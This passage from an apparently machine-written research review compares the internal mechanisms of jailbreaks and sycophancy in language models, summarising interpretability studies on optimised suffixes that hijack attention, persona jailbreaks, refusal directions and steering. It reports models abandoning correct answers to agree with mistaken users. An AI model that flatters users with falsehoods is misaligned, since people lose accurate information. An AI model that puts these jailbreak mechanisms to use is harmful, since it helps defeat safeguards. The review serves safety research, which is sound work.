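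In the third experiment, Gautam and colleagues identified attention heads that seemed to matter for compliance and switched off their output. This substantially reduced compliance with jailbreaks on new prompts. Responses to harmless instructions stayed close to normal, so the effect wasn't just a general rise in refusals. Smaller changes, such as adjusting the heads' attention or scaling their output, had weak and inconsistent effects. The experiment shows that certain heads help cause compliance, but not that they do so by attending to the wrapper.

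### Attacks that do work through attention

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, reach the opposite conclusion about attention. They studied three types of attack on four models and found that attention to the harmful request fell as the attacks became more effective. One attack adds an optimised suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that a program adjusts until the model complies. At the start of this attack on Gemma 2 9B, the request received about 0.8 times the attention it received without the suffix (the median across heads), and by the end it received about 0.3 times.

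But this compares early and late versions of a wrapper, so everything else about the wrapper changes too. Gautam and colleagues' comparison of complying and refusing runs is a better test of whether attention decides the outcome. Hu and colleagues also reduced attack success by making the models' attention more concentrated, but they acknowledge that this could work by making the model focus on the wrapper, miss the harmful request and so give a harmless answer.

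Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) provide the best evidence for distraction in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. In successful suffix attacks on Gemma 2 2B, they blocked attention to the suffix from the template tokens just before the reply, and nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text had much less effect. Conversely, copying the attention output at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed one succeed.

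This mechanism seems specific to optimised suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared them with random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the final template token as any of the others, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. An irrelevant historical fact didn't dominate the model's processing in this way, even though it is a clearer example of text that shouldn't matter.

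Arditi and colleagues found the same pattern with one suffix on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction and drew the attention of eight heads important for refusal away from the request, while random suffixes of the same length left the refusal direction strong. They also cite earlier work in which such suffixes had little effect on the model's representation of harmfulness. If that finding holds, these attacks are also cases where the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

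### Why the same disturbance can have different results

The disturbance a wrapper causes could still matter in Gautam and colleagues' results. The models refused every request in the main comparison when it came without a wrapper, so the wrapper clearly made a difference. As in Yao and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy, a disturbance of the same size could change one response but not another, depending on how strongly the model was already inclined to refuse. Gautam and colleagues don't report that inclination for each request, so this explanation can't be tested with their data. In the repeated samples of one prompt, the starting inclination was the same each time, and randomness in word choice was enough to produce both refusal and compliance.

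A general sensitivity to added text cannot by itself explain why jailbreaks succeed, because it is also present when the model refuses. Finding the same sensitivity in sycophancy would therefore be weak evidence of a shared component. A stronger claim would be that both failures share whatever turns the effect of the added text into a wrong response. For jailbreaks, that involves how the model recognises harm and responds to it, but an exam question with a wrong suggested answer contains no harm to recognise. A shared component would have to do something more general, such as determine how much weight the model gives to the user's words.

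## What happens inside a model when it gives in to a user's opinion

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may have computed the right answer but not given it. Alternatively, the user's opinion may have kept the model from computing the right answer, or the model may never have represented the user's claim as wrong. The first case would resemble jailbreaks in which the model represents a request as harmful but complies anyway.

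### Does the right answer form and then lose?

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each question opened with a sentence in which the user named a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often an opinion displaced a correct answer.

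To find where the preference changes, they applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. This method takes the residual stream partway through the network and passes it directly to the final step, which converts activations into scores for the next token. The result is a rough reading of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores of the four options:

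DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l_x is the score of option x, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four scores. The highest-scoring option always gets 1 and the lowest-scoring option gets 0. With raw scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the second option gets (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

In the first ten layers, Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's answer. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead on clean prompts, while the user's answer pulled ahead on wrapped prompts and dominated from about layer 19. Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that the model never strongly preferred the correct answer on wrapped prompts. That fits better with the second possibility, that the opinion keeps the correct answer from forming.

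They also patched activations at layer 32. Copying activations from the clean prompt into the wrapped prompt cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement on clean prompts to 47%. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so these swaps replaced an answer that was almost finished. They would change the output regardless of what caused it, so they can't show where the opinion took effect.

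Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the cause earlier in the network. For each question they used a clean prompt, a wrapped prompt naming a wrong option, and a control with no opinion in which two options had exchanged letters. The control also changes the letter the model should give, but for a legitimate reason. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly until the user stated an opinion. Then they copied activations at the final token from the clean run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer returned:

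recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_clean − Δ_changed)

Δ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. A recovery of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the control did almost nothing before layer 17, which suggests that the model retrieves its answer from that layer on. Patching the wrapped run began to restore the right answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. The logit lens doesn't show this early stage because the opinion isn't yet in a form that corresponds to an answer letter.

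In Llama, a small group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. When Chen and colleagues switched these heads off, most of the model's sycophancy disappeared and its accuracy on clean prompts barely fell. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread across more heads.

### A signal that the user is wrong

A model could still represent the user's answer as false, even if the right answer is never its top candidate. Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that this happens. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open models by how much their output changed when the user stated a wrong answer rather than a right one. A second ranking used true and false statements with no user opinion. Pandey calls this task "factual lying," although the model only judges whether the statements are true.

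Pandey compared the top 15 heads from each ranking in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. The two lists shared 13 heads, while two random lists of that length would share about one (15² / 208). Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Some of this overlap is ordinary reuse of heads across tasks, since unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic produced four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. Tasks that involved judging correctness produced 12 to 25 times the chance level.

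Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B to zero. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore affect how the model responds to a mistaken user, but the model can judge statements without them.

Removing the heads made the model *more* sycophantic, so they normally help it disagree. That fits the idea that they carry an error signal, but not Pandey's further conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. Chen and colleagues object that comparing wrong opinions with right ones is likely to pick out heads that track truth rather than heads that carry the opinion. One model could have both kinds, with the truth-tracking heads resisting the user's answer and the opinion-carrying heads promoting it.

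The result also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. The model's accuracy at judging statements was 50% before and after, which is chance for an even mix of true and false statements, so this test can't show that the model kept its knowledge. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundant pathways in larger models. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream still raised sycophancy by 10.5 points.

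In another experiment, Pandey cut Mistral 7B's sycophancy from 28% to 2% through preference training on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users. Pandey also trained a probe to detect when the user was wrong and tested it on true and false statements. Its AUC was 0.844 on the original model and 0.836 on the trained one. The error signal stayed almost as strong after the model had nearly stopped agreeing with mistakes, so finding the signal doesn't show whether the model will agree with the user.

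### Where steering works

Researchers can detect sycophancy in many parts of a network, but steering most of those parts changes little. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user says they don't think it's right and asks if the model is sure. In Gemma 3 4B, probes for this behaviour reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs. Only a small subset of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave accurate probes.

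They then steered each part against the direction its probe had learned. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user challenged them.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
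| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

In Llama, steering along a random direction, the control, reduced sycophancy slightly more than steering along the probe directions did in the MLP or residual stream, so those two reductions may have had nothing to do with what the probes had learned. Only steering the attention heads clearly beat the control in both models. The advantage was smaller on other questions. On MMLU, steering the heads lowered Llama's sycophancy rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, compared with 61.9% for a random direction.

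The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apologetic phrases, while those with the least accurate probes spread their attention across the conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by weakening the influence of that doubt, but they treat the attention patterns as a correlation and didn't test the explanation by blocking attention to the doubt.

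The near-perfect probe accuracy may have the same weakness as Gautam and colleagues' probes for jailbreaks. The probes may be detecting that the model has already given in, which is much easier than predicting that it will. In Genadi and colleagues' example of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic conversation, only the second answer differs, so a probe could tell the two apart only from that answer.

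### A search that found no usable direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a signal, before the reply begins, that the model would give in. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer in four ways: with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that other people disagreed. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively.

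For each question where a model gave in to some challenges but not others, the researchers subtracted its average activations when it held firm from its average activations when it gave in. They then averaged these differences over questions to get a candidate direction for giving in. In a pilot with Qwen, this direction seemed to work well, with an AUC of 0.81.

That score came from the examples used to find the direction. The pilot had 52 examples, and each activation contained 1,536 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, the method can find a direction that separates almost any two groups, including groups with random labels. Aamir and Bin Adil guarded against this in four ways:

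- They held out all the conversations about one question, found the direction from the rest, and tested it on the held-out ones. Holding out single conversations would leak information, because conversations about one question share most of their text.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. A real signal had to beat the average shuffled score by at least two standard deviations.
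- They used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the prompt contained a challenge at all, to check that it could detect a known difference.
- They set a minimum AUC of 0.70 in advance, below which they would not go on to test whether removing the direction changed behaviour.

The pilot's AUC fell to 0.53 on held-out questions. With the full data, the best held-out score was 0.582 for Qwen, just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and 0.548 for Llama, below its threshold of 0.581. The direction for whether a challenge was present scored 1.000 in both models. Neither candidate reached 0.70, so the researchers ran no causal test.

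This is good evidence that strong scores from small samples can be artefacts, but weaker evidence that these models contain no such direction. Detecting whether a challenge is present is easy because the prompts differ in length and format, so success there doesn't prove that the method could find something subtler. The matched comparisons also mix different challenges. Because the models always chose their most likely next token, the outcome for a given question could differ only if the challenge did. If the challenges work through different mechanisms, averaging across them could hide a signal.

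The behavioural results make that plausible. Qwen gave in to simple doubt more often than to emotional appeals (49.7% vs. 37.7% of the time), while Llama gave in to emotional appeals more often (52.4% vs. 37.8%). Aamir and Bin Adil note that their result is compatible with Genadi and colleagues' finding that steering the residual stream worked poorly, but they didn't examine individual attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues' steering had worked best.

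### Different kinds of sycophancy

Chen and colleagues compared a user who names a wrong answer with one who only expresses doubt. Eight of the ten attention heads most important for carrying a stated opinion were also in the top ten when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected after the model's first answer, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words. When the user only asked whether the model was sure, the overlap fell to four of ten. Some of the heads involved in that case encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. A user who only expresses doubt offers no alternative to adopt, so the model must begin giving in by abandoning its first answer.

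Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, and also for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). Steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in agreement with true claims or praise averaged 1.0 point. Early layers may therefore represent agreement in general, while later layers distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

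In the experiments behind these figures, Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions the model could already answer correctly, so agreeing with a correct user didn't require it to change its answer. The figures therefore don't show that developers can remove sycophancy without affecting how a model responds to correct users. Shapira and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a model has to accept a correction. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they estimated how much setting each weight to zero would lower the probability of sycophantic replies. After excluding the weights most important for ordinary answers, they zeroed the 1,000 with the largest estimated effect.

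This reduced sycophancy on new questions and new wordings, with little effect on reading, factual recall or coding. It also made the models less likely to accept information from experts, reference works and tools, even when that information would have corrected a mistake. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% between two sycophancy selections that used different random samples. The overlap is therefore substantial but far from complete. They found no consistent sign that the original set also supported excessive praise for users' work or validation of their views.

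### Factual and opinion sycophancy in two models

Whether two kinds of sycophancy share a direction can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy, in which a model corrects a false claim but then accepts it, with opinion sycophancy, in which a model starts neutral but then endorses the user's view. In both cases, the user pushed back once and the model being studied wrote the next reply. The table shows the AUCs for probes trained on one kind and tested on both.

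| Probe trained on | Gemma 3 12B, factual | Gemma 3 12B, opinion | Llama 3.1 8B, factual | Llama 3.1 8B, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion sycophancy | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Gemma's probes transferred well and Llama's poorly, and steering showed the same difference between the models. Gemma's two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each changed both kinds of sycophancy by similar amounts. Llama's two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.11. Varying the strength of Llama's opinion direction changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but varying the factual direction changed that rate by only 19. The factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11.

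Steering Llama with both directions, each at its own strength, also worked better than steering with one combined direction. Without producing too many unusable replies, the lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 7% with two separate directions and 14% with the combined one. Part of the improvement may come from having more settings to try with two adjustable strengths than with one.

The contrast between Gemma and Llama could come partly from the data. Each model wrote its own replies, and Baez and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of those replies, so the probes could detect differences in style. The researchers balanced the examples for length and varied the topics and wording, but they acknowledge that other differences probably remain.

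Pandey found a clearer separation. Many of the heads that responded to factual errors also responded to opinions with no right answer, but the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular in every model tested, with absolute cosines below 0.14. This is compatible with the 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B because the two studies defined their directions differently. Pandey's factual direction separates wrong claims from right ones, a distinction that doesn't exist for matters of taste. Baez and colleagues' directions separate replies that give in from replies that don't, and a model can give in on either facts or taste.

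### What to compare with refusal

There is therefore no single sycophancy direction to compare with the refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction found using opinion sycophancy could be unrelated to the refusal direction even if one found using factual sycophancy overlapped with it. Testing only praise would reveal little about either type. A result for Gemma 3 12B is more likely to hold for both, but it may not hold for Llama.

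Pandey's opinion results also show why an overlap in attention heads isn't enough to establish a shared mechanism. The same heads can write unrelated information to the residual stream for different tasks, and zeroing the heads shared with opinions had small effects whose direction varied between models. If the same heads mattered for jailbreaks, researchers would still need to show that changing what those heads write alters both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility.

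Comparisons between directions also depend on when researchers measure the activations. The standard refusal direction comes from activations before the reply begins, while Baez and colleagues' sycophancy directions come from the end of a finished reply. This difference in timing could lower the cosine between two such directions, and features of the prompt or text unrelated to the model's choice could raise it. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads are a better starting point because they act before the answer and switching them off changes it.

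The weights that Shapira and colleagues identified are another candidate for a shared mechanism, because they also affect how readily a model accepts claims from sources other than the user. Some jailbreaks may rely on the same process, especially ones that supply a false persona or purpose. If so, zeroing weights chosen only from sycophancy examples should make these jailbreaks less effective. It should help less against requests hidden in code, because the model has trouble recognising the harm in them.

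## Comparing refusal and sycophancy inside the same model

Comparing a refusal direction from one model with a sycophancy direction from another can't show whether the two behaviours share parts of a network. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied both behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B with the same tools. They looked for the parts of the network that build each behaviour's signal and the parts that carry its effect to the reply.

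### Counting connections

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can treat one component's contribution to a later component as a separate connection and replace it without replacing the others. In this study, a circuit is a set of these connections. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured refusal at a point in layer 15, and there are 260,956 candidate connections before that point.

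To find a circuit, they compared a normal run with a corrupted one, ranked the connections by their estimated contribution to the difference, and tested sets of high-ranking ones in two ways. If m is the quantity of interest, then

faithfulness = [m(only the circuit normal) − m(corrupted)] / [m(normal) − m(corrupted)]

necessity = [m(normal) − m(only the circuit corrupted)] / [m(normal) − m(corrupted)]

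A circuit has 100% faithfulness if it restores the whole quantity on its own, and 100% necessity if corrupting it alone does as much damage as corrupting everything. A circuit counted as faithful if its faithfulness reached 85%.

For refusal, the measured quantity was the strength of the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15, and the corrupted run had that direction removed at every layer. A circuit of 699 connections, about 0.27% of the candidates, reproduced the signal with 98.8% faithfulness and 93.9% necessity.

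They then tested how much the signal matters for refusal, using a larger set, the 3,000 highest-ranking connections. Corrupting these lowered the log-odds of a refusal from 4.943 to −9.734, while corrupting random sets of the same size left it near 4.6. Restoring nothing but the layer-15 signal brought it back to 4.099, which recovers

(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) ≈ 94.2%

of the loss. Nearly all the effect of those 3,000 connections on refusal therefore passes through one number per token.

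Sycophancy was harder to isolate than refusal. The researchers gave the model the same questions under two instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for normal ones. They extracted a prompt direction at layer 15 and a response direction at layer 20, using activations averaged over the reply for the response direction. Rebuilding the prompt signal took 16,451 connections, about 24 times as many as for refusal. For the response signal, even the largest connected circuit they tried, with 14,656 connections, reached only 77% faithfulness.

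The response direction also explained less of the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one as the difference in average log-probability per token. The preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other, a gap of 0.397. Copying only the response signal from the run with the other instruction into the sycophantic run removed 29.7% of the gap, copying everything else in the layer removed 48.5%, and copying the whole layer removed 80.8%.

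When the researchers steered the model against refusal or sycophancy, a small share of the later connections carried the effect to the reply in each case.

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that rebuild the prompt signal | 699 (0.27%) | 16,451 (6.3%) |
| Connections that carry steering to the reply | 8,000 (4.1%) | 2,998 (4.3%) |
| Behaviour without steering | 98.4% refused | Sycophancy score 80.2 |
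| With steering | 3.1% | 38.7 |
| Steering through the circuit only | 9.4% | 39.4 |
| Steering through a random circuit only | 98.4% | 79.7 |

But a circuit that carries steering is not necessarily the one that normally produces the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also traced connections from the sycophantic instruction straight to the answer. Corrupting 9,776 of these connections cut the sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but keeping only those intact gave a score of 27. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve most of the behaviour.

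### What the circuit sizes can't settle

On these results, refusal and sycophancy don't use identical circuits in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuits could still share a part, but the study compares only their sizes and doesn't measure their overlap. Both prompt circuits come from the same 260,956 candidate connections, so by chance they would share about 699 × 16,451 / 260,956 ≈ 44 of a possible 699. A count far above 44 would be interesting, but it would still need to be compared with the overlap between unrelated behaviours.

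The sizes are hard to compare because the refusal runs removed a direction at every layer, while the sycophancy runs replaced one signal with its value under the other instruction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn against comparing connection counts across unmatched targets. The 94.2% and 29.7% figures measure different things too. For refusal, the researchers damaged connections chosen for feeding the refusal signal and then repaired that signal, so a good recovery was likely. For sycophancy, they had to account for everything that differed between two instructions.

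The behaviours studied also differ from the two failures this report compares. The harmful requests had no jailbreak wrappers, so the study shows how the model refuses but not how a wrapper stops it from refusing. A model that follows an instruction to be sycophantic may work differently from one that gives in to a user's stated opinion.

### Two overrides

In both jailbreaks and sycophancy, the model may represent the relevant fact, that the request is harmful or that the user is wrong, and still comply or agree. A single component could be overriding this information in both cases, but the similarity alone does not show that.

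The parallel between jailbreaks and sycophancy is weaker than it looks. Requests hidden in code seem to suppress the model's harm signal, so there is nothing to override, and a user's opinion can take effect before the model forms the right answer. Pandey's error signal also remained after most of the sycophancy was gone, so its presence doesn't show that the model is overriding it.

Even if both overrides are real, they may use different parts of the model. Suppose a model refuses when its harm signal h exceeds some pressure to comply, a, and corrects the user when its error signal e exceeds some pressure to agree, b. Finding h and e intact in failed cases shows that a and b were large, but not whether they come from the same part of the model. Any network that computes information early and chooses its output later can produce this pattern for unrelated mistakes.

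Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, propose that the pressure to comply may come from a compliant character. They extracted a direction for this character by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions not to be, then added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56% of the replies were incoherent. Strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't restore refusals. Strengthening it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%, and removing the compliant direction at layer 20 raised them to 96.8%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the compliant character blocks its expression late in the network.

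However, the location of the block partly reflects where Zhong and Li put it. Removing a direction at layer 20 right after adding it there mostly undoes the addition, and removing it at layer 18 failed because it hadn't been added yet. The result at layer 22 is better evidence because two more layers had processed the change by then. Removing the compliant direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random one left them at 1.6%. Zhong and Li didn't measure sycophancy, so b remains unexplained.

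### Are both failures a change of character?

A broader version of this idea, similar to Shah's account of pressure on the assistant persona, is that in both failures the model shifts from its usual assistant character to one that does whatever the user asks or says whatever the user wants to hear.

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, gave researchers a way to test whether sycophancy and jailbreaks involve a common change of character. Its automated method starts from a description of a trait, generates responses that do and don't show it, filters them, and subtracts one set's average activations from the other's to get a direction for the trait. The Qwen2.5-7B circuit study used this method to find its response direction. A direction for sycophancy supports a common change of character only if it also affects jailbreaks.

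*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports how often models comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on data showing a trait, before any steering. The fine-tuning raised expression of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 8% of harmful requests from HarmBench after training on sycophantic data, compared with 61% after training on hallucinations. The gap was similar in Qwen2.5-7B (20% against 72%). A model can evidently become almost completely sycophantic and still refuse most harmful requests. The paper gives no compliance rates for the original models, though, so the sycophantic data may have weakened refusal somewhat.

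In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style and fine-tuned five models on the results. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. They also made about 7 points more errors on questions without a stated false belief, so only around 4 points of the increase are specific to the user's belief. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

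The cause of the extra errors is disputed. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the damage from this kind of fine-tuning to the change in training data rather than to warmth. Whatever the cause, the training changed sycophancy but not refusal. The refusal test used harmful requests without jailbreak wrappers, so warm models could still be easier to jailbreak.

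### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single dimension that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's replies. The axis is the default assistant's average activations minus the average across the roles.

Their jailbreaks told the model to adopt a character likely to cooperate. These obtained harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked directly. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, mostly because the model gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Lu and colleagues also tried a lighter intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model drifts too far:

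h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest component along the axis that the formula allows. If τ is 5 and the activation's component is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise it to 5. If the component is 7, nothing changes. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

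The same axis affects sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 32B and Gemma 2 27B philosophical questions in which the user states a view. They measured the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the disagreeing one. Adding the axis with a positive coefficient, which means towards the assistant under Lu and colleagues' definition, lowered this score by 2.41 from 3.00 on Qwen and by 0.375 from 1.01 on Gemma. A direction built specifically for sycophancy lowered Qwen's score by less (1.97).

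Together, the two studies come closest to showing that one intervention reduces both failures in one model. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because random directions also lowered the score. Ten of them, added to Qwen at the same strength, lowered it by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The axis's effect was only about 1.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random directions on Qwen, and 1.5 on Gemma. The jailbreaks tested also work by changing the model's character, so a remedy based on character should work best on them. Neither study suggests that the axis would help with requests hidden in code.

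A deeper problem for the idea of a common shift is that Qwen was already sycophantic as its ordinary assistant self. Without steering, it sided with the user on 84% of the philosophical questions, whereas a persona jailbreak pulls the model out of its assistant character. Kelkar and colleagues also steered Qwen from its default character towards a skeptic and towards a devil's advocate, which lowered its sycophancy score by 1.82 and 2.27. Moving towards the assistant and moving away from it in a critical direction therefore both reduced sycophancy, so distance from the default character can't determine it. Distance doesn't fully determine harmfulness either. Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers, and an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant.

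### Steering with one behaviour's direction and scoring the other

Steering experiments on the two behaviours give mixed support for a link between them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* suggests that sycophancy steering makes jailbreaks succeed more often because the sycophancy directions point partly against refusal. In five of the six models tested, the cosine similarity between each behaviour's steering direction and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation across nine behaviours in how steering changed the success of one attack.

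Subtracting the refusal component from the steering directions reduced their average effect on jailbreaks by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, which suggests that overlap isn't the whole cause. Refusal may have more dimensions than the one the researchers subtracted, or later layers may rebuild it. The researchers also didn't check whether the sycophancy direction still produced sycophancy after the subtraction.

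*SteeringSafety* hypothesises that the reverse effect, of refusal removal on sycophancy, occurs because networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so changing one concept disturbs unrelated ones. If so, the two behaviours would interfere with each other without relying on a component that serves the same function in both.

General compliance is another possible explanation. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models to comply more readily with harmless requests made every tested model easier to jailbreak. If a sycophancy direction also contains some general willingness to comply, steering with it could have the same effect.

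### An experiment that could find a shared component

Each of these experiments leaves out part of the comparison. A fuller test would use one model, and Qwen2.5-7B is a sensible choice because much of this work already covers it.

1. Extract a sycophancy direction from exam questions on which a user's wrong opinion changes the answer, and a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. Add a third direction, the difference between wrapped requests that succeed and wrapped requests that fail, because the refusal direction alone doesn't capture what a jailbreak changes. Measure all three at the same layers, before the reply begins, and check them on questions held out from the extraction.
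2. Compare the directions by cosine, against both random directions and directions for unrelated behaviours.
3. Add each direction at several strengths and score both failures every time.
4. Remove each direction and score both failures again. Steering shows what a direction can do, while removal tests whether the model was relying on it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the random and unrelated directions.

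Small cosines are easy to misread in the second step. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/√3,584 ≈ 0.017. A cosine of 0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero, far larger than chance would explain, but it means that only 0.1² = 1% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

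Neither figure measures how much a shared part matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a simple approximation in which the effect of steering is proportional to the cosine, so a cosine of 0.1 would give about 10% of the effect of steering along the other direction. Stronger steering makes up for a small overlap. Zhong and Li added a compliant direction to Llama that had a cosine of only −0.18 with refusal, which they take to rule out direct cancellation. But they added it at three times a reference length, so it pushed against refusal by 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length, which could account for some of the lost refusals.

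Random directions are also too weak a baseline, because directions extracted from the same chat model tend to share some structure whatever they represent. Zhong and Li measured a cosine of 0.127 between the compliant direction and an assistant axis in Qwen2.5-7B, although they regard the two as distinct. A cosine of 0.1 between the sycophancy and refusal directions would therefore be unremarkable.

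A low cosine wouldn't rule out a shared component either. Kelkar and colleagues' critical-role directions had cosines below 0.17 with the purpose-built sycophancy direction but achieved 68% of its effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Different directions can affect the same later computation, and even perpendicular ones can interact, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. The behavioural scores in steps 3 and 4 should therefore carry more weight than the geometry.

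Those scores also need controls. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used random directions with cosines below 0.03 to the sycophancy direction, added at the same strength and positions. The test should use several random directions, because the results from Kelkar and colleagues' ten varied widely on Qwen. It should also steer toward unrelated behaviors, including shorter answers, general compliance with harmless requests, and agreement with users who are right, which Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer separately from sycophancy. Finally, it should count incoherent replies, refusals of harmless requests and failures to accept a correct suggestion, because a damaged or stubborn model can score well on both sycophancy and jailbreak tests.

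If removing the sycophancy direction reduces both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility, across several types of jailbreak, and removing the control directions reduces neither, a second test could narrow down the cause. The researcher would subtract the refusal component from the sycophancy direction, then remove the remaining direction from the model. If both failures still decrease, the shared part lies outside the standard refusal direction. If only sycophancy decreases, the original direction affected jailbreaks through its refusal component.

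## Whether the two failures move together across models and training stages

If one component caused both failures, and its strength varied between models, the more sycophantic models should also be easier to jailbreak. Researchers could test this without looking inside any model, by scoring both failures on many of them. But they have mostly reported other kinds of correlation, which are easy to mistake for this one:

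- A correlation across models shows whether models with high sycophancy scores also have high attack success rates.
- A correlation across responses shows whether a reply that flatters the user or agrees with them is also more likely to comply with a harmful request.
- A correlation across prompts shows whether the prompts that defeat one model also defeat another.

Only a correlation across models tests the prediction directly. If every model complied more often in the replies where it also flattered the user, the two scores would correlate across responses even if all the models had the same averages. There would then be no differences between models to correlate.

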